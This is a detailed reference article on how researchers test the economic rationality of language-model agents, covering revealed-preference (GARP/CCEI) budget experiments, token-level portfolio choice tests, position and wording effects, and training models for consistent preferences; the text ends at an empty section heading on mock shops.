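# Experiments testing the economic rationality of language-model agents in simulated markets and games

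## What economic rationality means and how a language model is tested for it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have tested such models with the laboratory experiments that economists use on people. They give a model a budget and a price list, or a production cost and some rival sellers, and record what it buys, bids or charges. In these experiments, a language-model agent is a model that receives a role, a goal and some information as text, and another program carries out its answer as an economic action. The experiments measure rationality in the economist's sense, which is narrower than the everyday one because it covers only how well choices serve a goal, not whether the goal itself is reasonable.

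Much of this work goes back to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, first released in January 2023. In it, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) argued that economists could treat a language model the way they treat *Homo economicus*, the calculating person of economic theory, by giving it money, information and preferences and observing what it does in a given situation. They called the simulated person *Homo silicus*. One of their demonstrations borrows a survey question from 1986, in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the people in the original survey called this unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question 100 times for each combination of four price rises and six political outlooks. The simulated respondents generally judged larger rises less fair, and the socialists judged the rises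 more harshly than the libertarians did. The first draft used GPT-3, which is now long obsolete, but the February 2026 revision covers dozens of later models.

Horton and colleagues wanted to predict people's behaviour, and they treated the study of the models themselves as a separate, worthwhile project. That project has grown quickly because firms now want agents that shop, negotiate and trade for them. A firm auditing such an agent cares more about whether it wastes money than whether it resembles a person. The same finding can therefore be good for one purpose and bad for the other. In one of Horton and colleagues' experiments, all five models leaned towards whichever budget split the question presented as the existing one, as people do. This tendency counts in favour of using a model as a human surrogate, a use that remains in dispute, and against using it as a purchasing agent.

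### Three standards of rationality

Economists judge whether behaviour is rational by at least three standards, so a claim that a model "is rational" means little unless the reader knows which standard the experiment used.

An agent's choices are consistent if they could all have come from trying to get the most of a single thing. An agent plays a best response if it could not have done better by acting differently, given what everybody else did. When no participant could gain by changing its own strategy alone, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. A market is efficient if its participants together capture all the gains that trade makes possible.

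An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is an equilibrium, even though both would earn more if both cooperated. An agent instructed to care only about the players' total payoff cooperates every time. Its choices are consistent and good for the pair, but they reduce its own earnings. Horton and colleagues gave agents instructions of this kind in games about dividing money, and with a few exceptions the agents followed them.

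### Revealed preference and the consistency test

Nobody can directly observe the preferences of a language model or a person. Economists therefore infer preferences from what a chooser picked when other options were affordable, a method called revealed preference.

Suppose a chooser has 20 to spend on two goods. When the prices are 1 and 2, it buys 4 units of the first good and 8 of the second, written (4,8). When the prices are 2 and 1, it buys (8,4). Each purchase costs exactly 20. Both times the chooser buys more of the more expensive good, which is odd but not inconsistent in itself. The choices are inconsistent because each time the other bundle would have cost only 16, so the chooser could have bought it and had 4 left over. If the chooser prefers more to less, no fixed ranking of bundles can produce both choices.

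A trader could also exploit such a chooser by buying (8,4) at the first prices for 16 and selling it to the chooser at the second prices for 20. The trader could then buy (4,8) at the second prices for 16 and sell it to the chooser at the first prices for 20. The trader would keep 8 of the 40 that the chooser spends.

The general rule behind the example is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. On occasion t, the chooser faces prices pₜ and buys bundle xₜ, which costs pₜ·xₜ. If pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, the chooser could have afforded xₛ when it bought xₜ, so its choice reveals that it likes xₜ at least as much. These comparisons form chains: if the choices rank a at or above b and b at or above c, they rank a at or above c. GARP requires that whenever a chain ranks xₜ at or above xₛ, pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ. In words, xₜ must have cost at least as much as xₛ when the chooser bought xₛ.

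The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function, in which more is better, explains every choice as the best the chooser could afford. (A utility function gives each bundle a score, and "concave" means, roughly, that extra units add less and less to it.) Equivalently, each occasion t can be assigned a utility number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of occasions s and t. The example fails this condition. The first purchase requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −4λ₁, and the second requires u₁ − u₂ ≤ −4λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −4(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

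Revealed-preference theorems are useful for testing language models because the experimenter doesn't need a set of correct answers. This is central to the case Andrews (2026) makes in *Revealed Rationality* for applying them to AI systems. He argues that if a model's choices satisfy GARP, no other test of the same choices can show that they are inconsistent with maximising a utility function. He also warns that the utility function could be a terrible one, so a consistent model may pursue something its user would hate.

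An agent can also satisfy GARP by following a very simple rule, such as always spending half its budget on each of two goods without reading the prices. Its choices satisfy GARP on any set of budgets because this rule maximizes a standard textbook utility function. A perfect score therefore does not show that the agent weighed its options.

### Measuring how large the inconsistency is

GARP either holds or fails, so someone who makes one small mistake in 25 decisions can fail it. Most experiments therefore report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest number e for which the contradictions disappear when every budget is multiplied by e to determine what the chooser could have afforded. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 16 out of 20 each time. When the budgets shrink to 16, neither rejected bundle costs strictly less than the budget,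 so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 16/20 = 0.8.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first such test on GPT-3.5, which it found more consistent than people. It explains that a score of 0.95 means some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above everything more than 5% cheaper. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) interprets a score of e as meaning that the chooser acts as if its income were only the share e of what it really has. The chooser in the example did badly compared with people, whose average scores on comparable tasks range from 0.881 to 0.980 for choices involving risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for choices involving sharing with somebody else, according to *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025).

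The CCEI can equal 1, its highest value, even when choices violate GARP. Suppose the second purchase had been 6⅔ units of each good. At the first prices that bundle costs exactly 20, so the chooser could have afforded it but chose (4,8). At the second prices the chooser bought it even though (4,8) was cheaper, which violates GARP. But if the budgets shrink by any amount, the chooser can no longer afford the bundle at the first prices and the violation disappears, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, the chooser always spends its whole budget, and some other mild conditions hold. Random prices are common in these experiments.

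### When a test is too easy to pass

A high score is evidence of rationality only if a careless chooser would have scored lower. Economists call a test's ability to detect careless choices its power, and it depends on how the budget lines cross. In the example, a choice can contribute to a contradiction only if it falls in the third of its budget line that lies inside the other budget. Someone who picked a random point on each line would land in both thirds, and so fail the test, one time in nine.

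Adding budgets makes a GARP test stricter, because each new budget adds chances for a contradiction, but adding goods makes it more lenient. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) give an example with two budgets and two goods in which about 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP. With a third good, the share rises to about 95%. They prove that, for a fixed number of budgets and under fairly weak conditions on prices, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. This happens because a contradiction requires at least one choice that tilts spending heavily towards particular goods, and when there are many goods, such choices are a tiny share of all possible choices.

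In real shopping data, a GARP test usually fails to detect that purchases came from two different households rather than one consistent shopper. Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, pooled the grocery purchases of pairs of American households as if a single person had made them. The pooled purchases satisfied GARP with an average probability of 0.99.

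Andrews expects consistency tests to be more demanding for language models in settings richer than the usual two goods, since thousands of answers can be collected from a model for very little money. Given Crawford and Tian's result, these settings should include more budgets, not just more goods. They also find that better experimental designs can slow the loss of power but not stop it. Researchers usually check a test's power by simulating random choices from the same budgets. Wang and colleagues did this with 100 simulated agents, which scored significantly lower than all four language models in the experiment, so their 25 budgets can at least distinguish the models' choices from random ones.

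GARP also assumes that the chooser's preferences stay the same during the test. People's tastes seldom change within an hour, but one line of instructions can change a language model's apparent tastes, so Andrews advises giving the model one role for a whole batch of questions and testing consistency within that role. Differences between what a model buys as a student and what it buys as a banker don't show that its choices are inconsistent.

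### Assigned reservation prices

Consistency tests do not specify the chooser's goal. To judge whether a bid was too high or a market missed a beneficial trade, the experimenter has to know what each unit was worth to each participant. Experimenters normally set these values in advance, assigning every buyer a reservation price, the most it should pay for a unit, and every seller a cost, the least it should accept. A buyer earns its reservation price minus the price it pays, and a seller earns the price it receives minus its cost.

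Wang and colleagues reprint the instructions that the economists Charles Plott and Vernon Smith wrote for human traders. Under these instructions, a seller who sells two units at $100 each, with a total cost of $190 listed on their sheet, earns $10. The experimenter pays out total profits in cash at the end. Plott and Smith left the commodity unnamed so that a trader's fondness for a particular product wouldn't affect their trading.

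Allocative efficiency is the realised gains from trade as a share of the largest possible gains, and it can be calculated once traders' values and costs are assigned. Suppose two buyers have reservation prices of 10 and 7, and two sellers have costs of 4 and 8. The largest possible gain is 6, which the group achieves when the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 4 and the others stay out. This is also the outcome in competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand and one unit changes hands at a price between 7 and 8. If the buyer at 7 instead trades with the seller at 4, and the buyer at 10 with the seller at 8, both trades can benefit both sides, but the gains are 3 and 2, a total of 5. Allocative efficiency is then 5/6, or about 83%.

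Experimenters pay human subjects in cash to make assigned values real to them. Under induced value theory, which underlies this practice, subjects must always want more of the reward, the reward must depend on their decisions, and it must outweigh their other motives. A language model receives no cash, and Wang and colleagues point out that the experimenter can only tell it to maximise a hypothetical payoff, which turns the reservation price into an instruction. A test with assigned prices therefore measures a mix of economic reasoning and obedience. This seems tolerable for an audit, because a purchasing agent in actual use would also get its spending limit from a line of text. It is a bigger problem when the aim is to predict what people do with their own money at stake.

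### One run of an experiment

The budget experiment that Wang and colleagues published in July 2025 is a good example of the procedure. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All four are well behind current models.

Wang and colleagues begin each run with a system message, the part of the input that sets the model's role. They tell the model to act as a human decision maker for 25 rounds, one of which will be drawn at random to determine the payoff. A second message gives the rules. In every round the model divides 100 points between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that pays. The message includes an example in which 90 points go to an asset that returns $0.80 a point and 10 to one that returns $0.20, so the payoff is either $72 or $2. The model must answer in a fixed format that a program can read. The program supplies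 new returns for each round and computes one CCEI from 25 valid answers. The researchers do 100 runs for each model.

Small choices of wording affect what the score means. In this version, the system message asks for decisions that "maximize your payoff". A model that takes this to mean the average payoff will score 1 if it puts all 100 points into whichever asset returns more, even if it has no attitude to risk. In the version about sharing money with a stranger, the message asks for solutions "that you like most", which leaves the goal more open.

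The experimenter also decides whether a model can draw on earlier rounds, because a language model keeps nothing from one query to the next unless the new query includes the earlier exchange. Horton and colleagues used this in their experiment on existing budget splits to show each simulated respondent every version of the question, which would have revealed the experiment's purpose to a person. Wang and colleagues included the earlier rounds because human subjects remember them. When they instead put all 25 questions into one message, the results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed, but Qwen's average score in the risk task fell from 0.980 to 0.739. A low score can therefore reflect the format of the questions as much as the model's ability to work with a budget.

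Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and gives each candidate token i a raw score zᵢ. The probability of choosing token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all candidates, where T is the temperature. If the only two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the model chooses the first 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 it should always choose the first in principle, but tiny numerical differences between computer chips can still change an answer. Wang and colleagues found that temperatures between 0 and 1 had no significant effect on consistency, and recommend using each model's default setting.

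Models sometimes refuse to answer, or divide 100 points into parts that don't add up to 100. Researchers commonly discard these invalid answers and ask again. This is harmless when such answers are rare, but if a model fails mainly on the hard questions, discarding its failures overstates its performance. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments and found that only four reported how many answers were invalid.

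### What counts as one subject

Chen and colleagues compared 347 people with 100 runs of GPT-3.5 for each kind of choice, and treated each run of 25 decisions as one observation. All the runs came from the same model, so they are not equivalent to 100 different people. The main comparison used temperature 0, where an identical prompt should return an identical answer, so repeated runs there add information only to the extent that the prices or wording differ.

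Raising the temperature does not produce a sample of different people either. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on method in psychology, answers from fresh queries may be independent draws from one model's range of outputs, but treating them as independent participants inflates the sample and makes the results look more precise than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts or whole runs, rather than the number of answers. Horton and colleagues took a similar precaution in a simulated hiring experiment, where they asked each of 43 models about 24 scenarios, five times per scenario. They calculated their margins of error by treating all the answers from one model as a single cluster.

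How much this matters depends on the question. For someone auditing a particular agent, a hundred repeated runs are a good sample of what that model does with those settings. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) supports generalising from such runs to the same model with the same settings and similar prompts. Claims about language models in general require testing many models, which are still not fully independent of one another, and claims about people require a comparison with human participants.

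## Budget and menu experiments on single models

### The first test, on GPT-3.5

In 2023 Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT, chose as if it were maximising a single utility function. In each run the model made 25 decisions, each time dividing 100 points between two goods at random prices. The researchers used four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the decision maker and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They ran the experiment 100 times for each pair, collecting 10,000 decisions in total.

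In 100 runs on each topic, GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP 95 times for risk, 89 for time, 81 for sharing and 92 for food. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated choosers who picked random points on the same budgets violated GARP.

Chen and colleagues then changed the format of the question. The original prompt gave prices as the number of units that one point buys. One variation gave the number of points that one unit costs, which is the same information upside down. In another, the model had to pick one of 11 listed points on the budget line instead of naming any division it liked. The average CCEI fell in every domain:

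| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices inverted | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, menu of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

People also became less consistent about risk and time when the format changed, but GPT-3.5's scores fell further. Its response to prices weakened as well. In the original format, the model bought less of a good when its relative price rose, and the rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity was −0.95 or stronger in all four domains. With inverted prices, the correlation was close to zero for risk and time. For sharing it was positive (0.267), so the model tended to buy more of a good when its relative price rose.

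Chen and colleagues guess that the model may fall back on the midpoint when the format is unfamiliar, because phrases like "50-50 split" are common in texts about dividing things. Menus may instead evoke the phrase "all or nothing", which would explain why GPT-3.5 picked so many extreme options from them.

They also estimated the two-parameter utility function that best fits the choices in each domain. The first parameter, α, is the weight on one of the two goods, so 0.5 means that the chooser values them equally. The second, ρ, measures how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other. At ρ = 1, a chooser with equal weights buys only the cheaper good, and at lower values it spreads its spending more evenly. GPT-3.5's estimates hardly differed between domains: α was between 0.501 and 0.512, and ρ between 0.466 and 0.520. Among people, α ranged from 0.513 for money today to 0.735 for their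 own money versus a stranger's, and ρ from 0.330 to 0.981. Individual people also varied far more than GPT-3.5's runs did.

It would be odd for a chooser to trade its own income against a stranger's on the same terms as meat against tomatoes, but a mechanical rule would produce this pattern. The rule is to divide the points in proportion to the exchange rates in the prompt. If one point buys 0.8 units of the first good and 0.2 of the second, the first gets 80 points and the second 20. This matches the best purchase when α and ρ are both 0.5, which has quantities in the ratio x₁/x₂ = (p₂/p₁)² and therefore spending in the ratio p₂ : p₁. A chooser that followed the rule in all four kinds of choice would score a perfect CCEI and get estimates close to GPT-3.5's. The averages don't prove that the model did this. But a chooser that kept dividing points in proportion to the displayed numbers after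 the inversion would buy equal amounts of both goods at any prices, which fits the near-zero correlations for risk and time. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because buying equal amounts every time is also perfectly consistent, and GPT-3.5's choices were not.

### Later models and assigned roles

Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four models in 2025, and the larger models no longer had trouble with menus. GPT-4o averaged 1.000 for risk and 0.994 for sharing, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.000 and 0.999, and a menu of 21 options hardly changed either model's scores. In the risk task, the menu lowered the scores of the two small models, from 0.953 to 0.853 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.980 to 0.902 for Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues do not report a test with inverted prices, which caused GPT-3.5's worst result.

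Wang and colleagues also gave the models 14 roles that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. None of the roles significantly changed any model's consistency. Chen and colleagues had found the same for GPT-3.5 with a shorter list of roles.

The roles did change what the models chose. Wang and colleagues gave the same four models one-shot decisions about dividing money, contributing to a common fund and taking a risk. Assigning a role significantly shifted the average choice in 36% of the comparisons, and switching from open answers to a menu did so in 55%. A firm that assigns a role presumably wants some change in behaviour, but it is unlikely to want its agent's generosity to depend on whether the prompt lists the options.

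According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that expert personas such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" made models' choices substantially less consistent with GARP. This conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose roles included occupations. The difference could come from the models, the budgets or the wording of the role prompts, and testing both sets of roles on the same models and budgets would help settle it. Until then, anyone who gives a purchasing agent an expert persona should test the agent with that persona.

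Andrews also mentions that Seror (2024) extended GARP tests to moral choices and found that these choices varied across the models tested. Moral questions suit the method because the experimenter does not have to decide which answer is right.

### Reading a preference from a single token

A budget experiment shows what a model chose but not how close the decision was. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure this using the raw scores that a model computes before it picks a word. In June 2026 they tested seven open models, whose scores anyone can read, and five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All 12 are older or smaller than the leading models of October 2026.

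Each prompt describes two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) and ends with the words "I choose Option". The next token, A or B, is the model's choice, so the model cannot reason first. Buchanan and Foster compare this to fast, intuitive judgement in people and say they measure a model's default preference before it deliberates.

Their method uses an exact match between the way a language model picks a token and a standard economic theory of choice, the random utility model. The language model follows the softmax rule, which picks token i with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the token's raw score and T is the temperature. In a random utility model, a chooser adds a random shock to the fixed value of each option and takes the option with the highest total.

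Token i has total zᵢ + Tεᵢ, where the shocks εᵢ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Token i has the highest total if εⱼ < εᵢ + (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T for every other token j. For a given εᵢ, this happens with probability equal to the product, over every other j, of exp(−e^(−εᵢ) · e^((zⱼ−zᵢ)/T)). To average over εᵢ, we multiply by the Gumbel density and substitute t = e^(−εᵢ). This gives the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K is the sum of exp((zⱼ − zᵢ)/T) over all tokens, including i. The integral equals 1/K, which is the softmax formula.

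The economist Daniel McFadden developed this model of choice in the 1970s for people, whose fixed values he had to estimate from their decisions. Researchers can read these values directly from an open language model. For the proprietary models, Buchanan and Foster mostly had to estimate them by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

The match is not evidence of rationality, because it holds for any program that picks words by softmax, including an untrained one that produces gibberish. It guarantees only that the scores rank the options within a single prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether the rankings from different prompts are consistent with one another, and Buchanan and Foster devised six tests of this.

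### Six tests on 12 models

All 12 models scored perfectly on two of the tests. In the dominance test, which the researchers call monotonicity, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other, and every model always gave the better portfolio the higher probability. In the continuity test, the researchers changed a portfolio in small steps, from one that the model ranked below a reference portfolio to one that it ranked above, so the preference had to switch somewhere along the way.

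A third test, completeness, measures how much probability the model puts on the permitted answers. Most models scored close to 1, but Llama-3.1-70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B.

For transitivity, Buchanan and Foster compared portfolios a, b and c in separate prompts. A model that prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. If it doesn't, a trader can sell it the three portfolios in a circle and collect a fee at every step. Four models never failed. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857, so it failed about one time in seven. (The text of the paper gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but the table has 0.857.)

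The models did badly on the other two tests. In the reflexivity test, A and B are the same portfolio, so a model should give each label half the probability. The index is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)), so a model that splits the probability 90% to 10% scores 0.2. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1.

The remaining test is for independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers add a third portfolio that is worse than the other two on both counts and check whether the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other stay the same. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the index is 2 / (1 + e^|D|). Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama-3.1-8B.

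| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | Risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
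| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

The scores for irrelevant alternatives exaggerate how much the models' choices change. Suppose a model chooses A over B with a probability of 99%, and adding a useless third option lowers A's share against B to 94%. The odds fall from 99 to about 16, so the index is only 0.27, yet the model still picks A over B almost every time. GARP depends only on which option a chooser takes, not on how strongly it prefers that option. Buchanan and Foster similarly note that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not, and that this instability affects actual choices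 only when two options are nearly equal in value.

The last column of the table comes from a utility function, V = μ − βR, fitted to each model's choices. μ is the expected return in percent, R is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the return, and a positive β indicates risk aversion. All 12 estimates of β are positive, and the largest is almost four times the smallest.

Differences of this size affect what a client owns. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. Their R values are 136 and 1,000, so the riskier portfolio has the higher V only if β is below 4/864, or about 0.0046. On these estimates, GPT-4o would favour the safer portfolio and GPT-4o mini the riskier one, although both come from OpenAI and neither has any instructions about risk.

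### Position and wording

Most of the good results describe preferences after a correction for position bias. Buchanan and Foster show every menu twice, with the portfolios swapped, and each time measure how far the score of the first portfolio listed exceeds that of the second. Half the difference between these two gaps is the preference. If A leads by 3 when A is listed first, and B leads by 1 when B is listed first, the content of the portfolios accounts for (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and position for (3 + 1)/2 = 2. This is a sensible way to isolate a preference, but an agent in use normally sees a menu only once and acts on the uncorrected scores.

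In an appendix, Buchanan and Foster report how often the seven open models picked the same slot in both versions of a menu, so that position and not content settled the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated the other, but it happened in 14% of those where the client had to accept more risk for more return, and in 42% of those where the fitted utility function valued the two portfolios equally. These results contradict Buchanan and Foster's argument that the bias has no economic consequence because position decides the choice only when the two portfolios are identical. In the 42%, both portfolios are equally good by the model's own fitted utility, but the client may have a different attitude to risk. The 14% covers ordinary investment decisions.

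The paper's estimates can also be used to express the bias roughly in terms of expected return. For Llama-3.1-8B, being listed first is worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return, in an experiment where returns range from 2% to 18%. For Qwen 3 (14B), it is worth about 2.2 points. Gemma 4 slightly favors the second option, by less than half a point.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. Llama-3.1-8B's bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the scale of the raw scores. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but much better compliance from models that used additional reasoning tokens. The agents that people currently trust with purchases usually reason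 before acting, so single-token results are at best indirect evidence about them.

Wording matters even more than position for some models. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the seven open models with two other prompts, a compact table and a paraphrase with neutral synonyms. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Llama-3.1-8B's β was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with the paraphrase and 0.0002 with the table, so it was one of the more cautious models with the original prompt and practically indifferent to risk with the table. Its transitivity was at least 0.979 with all three prompts.

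The comparison between models also depends on the prompt, so the "almost fourfold" difference is a result for one prompt only. Among the seven open models, the β of the most risk-averse is less than three times that of the least risk-averse with the paraphrase prompt, but more than 40 times with the table prompt.

### From a high score to a preference

Consistent choices don't establish that a model has a stable preference, as Llama-3.1-8B's three attitudes to risk illustrate. Researchers compute a consistency score within a single wording, and a model's preference can change from one wording to another.

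In the budget example from the start of this reference, a chooser with 20 to spend contradicted itself by buying (4,8) at prices 1 and 2 and (8,4) at prices 2 and 1. Now suppose that a model always spends 20% of its budget on the first good under one prompt wording and always 80% under another. It will make the same two purchases if it sees the first prices with the first wording and the second prices with the second. Testing either wording alone will give a perfect CCEI of 1, however many budgets the test includes, so a researcher will find the contradiction only by pooling the choices from both wordings.

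A model can also score well by following a fixed rule instead of weighing its options. Chen and colleagues were concerned that GPT-3.5's choices might cluster in one place, so they checked that it bought less of a good as the price rose. But an agent that always spends 50 points on each good also passes this check, because 50 points buy fewer units at a higher price. Its correlation between price and quantity is exactly −1, stronger than any GPT-3.5 achieved.

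A model's preferences can also be real and stable but bad. Andrews cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility and sometimes have unappealing goals. He adds that Ajayi and colleagues (2026) later found substantial remaining incoherence in stress tests, so the claim that larger models largely satisfy the axioms is in dispute.

The tests are still useful, and they are most informative when a model fails, because a counterparty could exploit the weakness. Andrews points to Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who constructed sequences of trades that extract value from models with intransitive preferences. Consistency may also go along with competence. According to Andrews, Paleka and colleagues (2025) found that models whose probabilities were more consistent with one another also made more accurate forecasts, which can eventually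 be checked against events.

Some of the gaps can be fixed. Andrews recommends writing each choice problem in formal terms, producing several descriptions of it, and counting contradictory choices across the descriptions as a violation. This would expose the model in the example above. He also suggests testing each model in many settings, such as groceries, retirement savings and time allocation, and having a second model search for problems the first is likely to fail.

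Human data give some support to his expectation that tests with richer budgets are harder to pass. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, use an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided money among three assets 50 times. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870, well below the averages for people given Chen and colleagues' 25 two-good budgets. The comparison is loose because the participants and tasks differ, but it suggests that a CCEI of 0.997 on 25 simple budgets is not good evidence that an agent will choose consistently when it fills a shopping basket.

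Andrews also proposes a stricter test for choices under uncertainty. An agent that maximises expected utility must keep the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is, and the same utility function for money, across all its decisions. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito worked out the condition a finite list of purchases must meet to be consistent with this. A model could satisfy GARP on such a list but fail their condition, for instance because it acts as if rain were likely in one decision and unlikely in the next. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no test of this kind on a language model.

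### Consistent choices and correct answers

Other researchers test economic rationality with questions that have a right answer. The best-known example is STEER, a benchmark by Raman and colleagues (2024). Andrews describes it as a taxonomy of elements of rationality, from which a user can compile a report card for each model. A successor, STEER-ME, focuses on microeconomics.

Such benchmarks test whether a model can find a known answer, while the experiments in this section test its preferences. A firm's costs and the price determine which output maximises its profit, but whether to accept more risk for a higher return depends on how much the investor dislikes risk. Buchanan and Foster start from this distinction. They argue that a model can reason well and still have no stable preference, because skill at finding known answers does not determine how to trade one aim against another.

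Neither consistent choices nor skill at economics problems guarantees the other. A program that always splits its budget in half satisfies GARP but cannot answer economics questions, while a model that can derive a demand curve may still choose a portfolio because it is listed first. Both kinds of result are therefore useful to someone who wants to delegate purchases. A benchmark score is the better guide to whether the agent will calculate correctly, and a consistency test is the better guide to whether it will make the same decision again if the prompt changes slightly.

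### Training models to choose consistently

Developers could also use consistency scores in training, because a program can calculate them without human labels. Andrews proposes adding a penalty of 1 − CCEI to the training loss. The penalty is zero whenever any utility function explains the choices, so a model could reach zero just by ignoring prices and splitting every budget in half. Andrews says such penalties should supplement other training signals, not replace them, and the half-and-half rule shows why.

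Aguiar and Kashaev have other concerns about the penalty: that it could disturb training in unexpected ways, that developers would have to choose its weight, and that the CCEI is highly sensitive to the design of the test. They put the economics into the training data instead. A program generated 50,000 artificial shoppers with 50 purchases each, drawing every purchase at random and keeping it only if the shopper's history still satisfied GARP. They then trained Chronos-2, Amazon's general forecasting model, on these histories.

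After this training, Chronos-2 received the first 35 decisions of each of the 154 people and predicted the next ones. Its error was 31% lower than the original model's for the next decision, and 17% to 18% lower over the next 5, 10 or 15. This is encouraging, especially since most of those people violated GARP. But Chronos-2 works on series of numbers and is not a language model. The experiment measured how well it predicts human choices and did not test whether similar training would make a language model's own choices more consistent.

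Buchanan and Foster come closer to answering it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to have a particular attitude to risk. For each training menu they calculated the difference in V between the two portfolios at the β they wanted, multiplied it by a constant, and adjusted the model until the gap between its scores for A and B matched. One version had a target β of 0.0001, which is almost neutral towards risk, and the other 0.0045. On menus that the models had not seen in training, the estimates came out at 0.000087 and 0.00456. (The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its own standard errors both lie clearly outside, more than three standard errors from the estimates. The misses are still too small to matter in practice.)

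Matching the target preference did not by itself make the models indifferent to irrelevant options. In an earlier round of training that focused on the score gaps, the index for irrelevant alternatives was only 0.355 for the nearly neutral model and 0.587 for the cautious one. Buchanan and Foster then added separate penalties for reacting to position, a useless third option and several other things, and the scores rose to 0.948 and 0.800. This slightly lowered the cautious model's transitivity, from 0.999 to 0.958. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 before any training to about 0.99 in both models.

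Developers can therefore train away position bias, at least in a small model that answers with one token and on menus like those it was trained on. The two trained models have broadly similar consistency scores, but their aversion to risk differs by a factor of about 50, so a client choosing between them would need to know β.

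## Randomised experiments in simulated shops and marketplaces

An investment menu with two numbers per option leaves out most of the information a shopping agent has to handle. A page in an online shop shows prices, brands, pictures, star ratings, review counts and advertising labels, and there is no general way to say how many dollars a tenth of a star is worth. Researchers have therefore built mock shops where they control everything on the page and use an agent's purchases to estimate how much weight it gives to each detail.

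### How a mock shop measures preference

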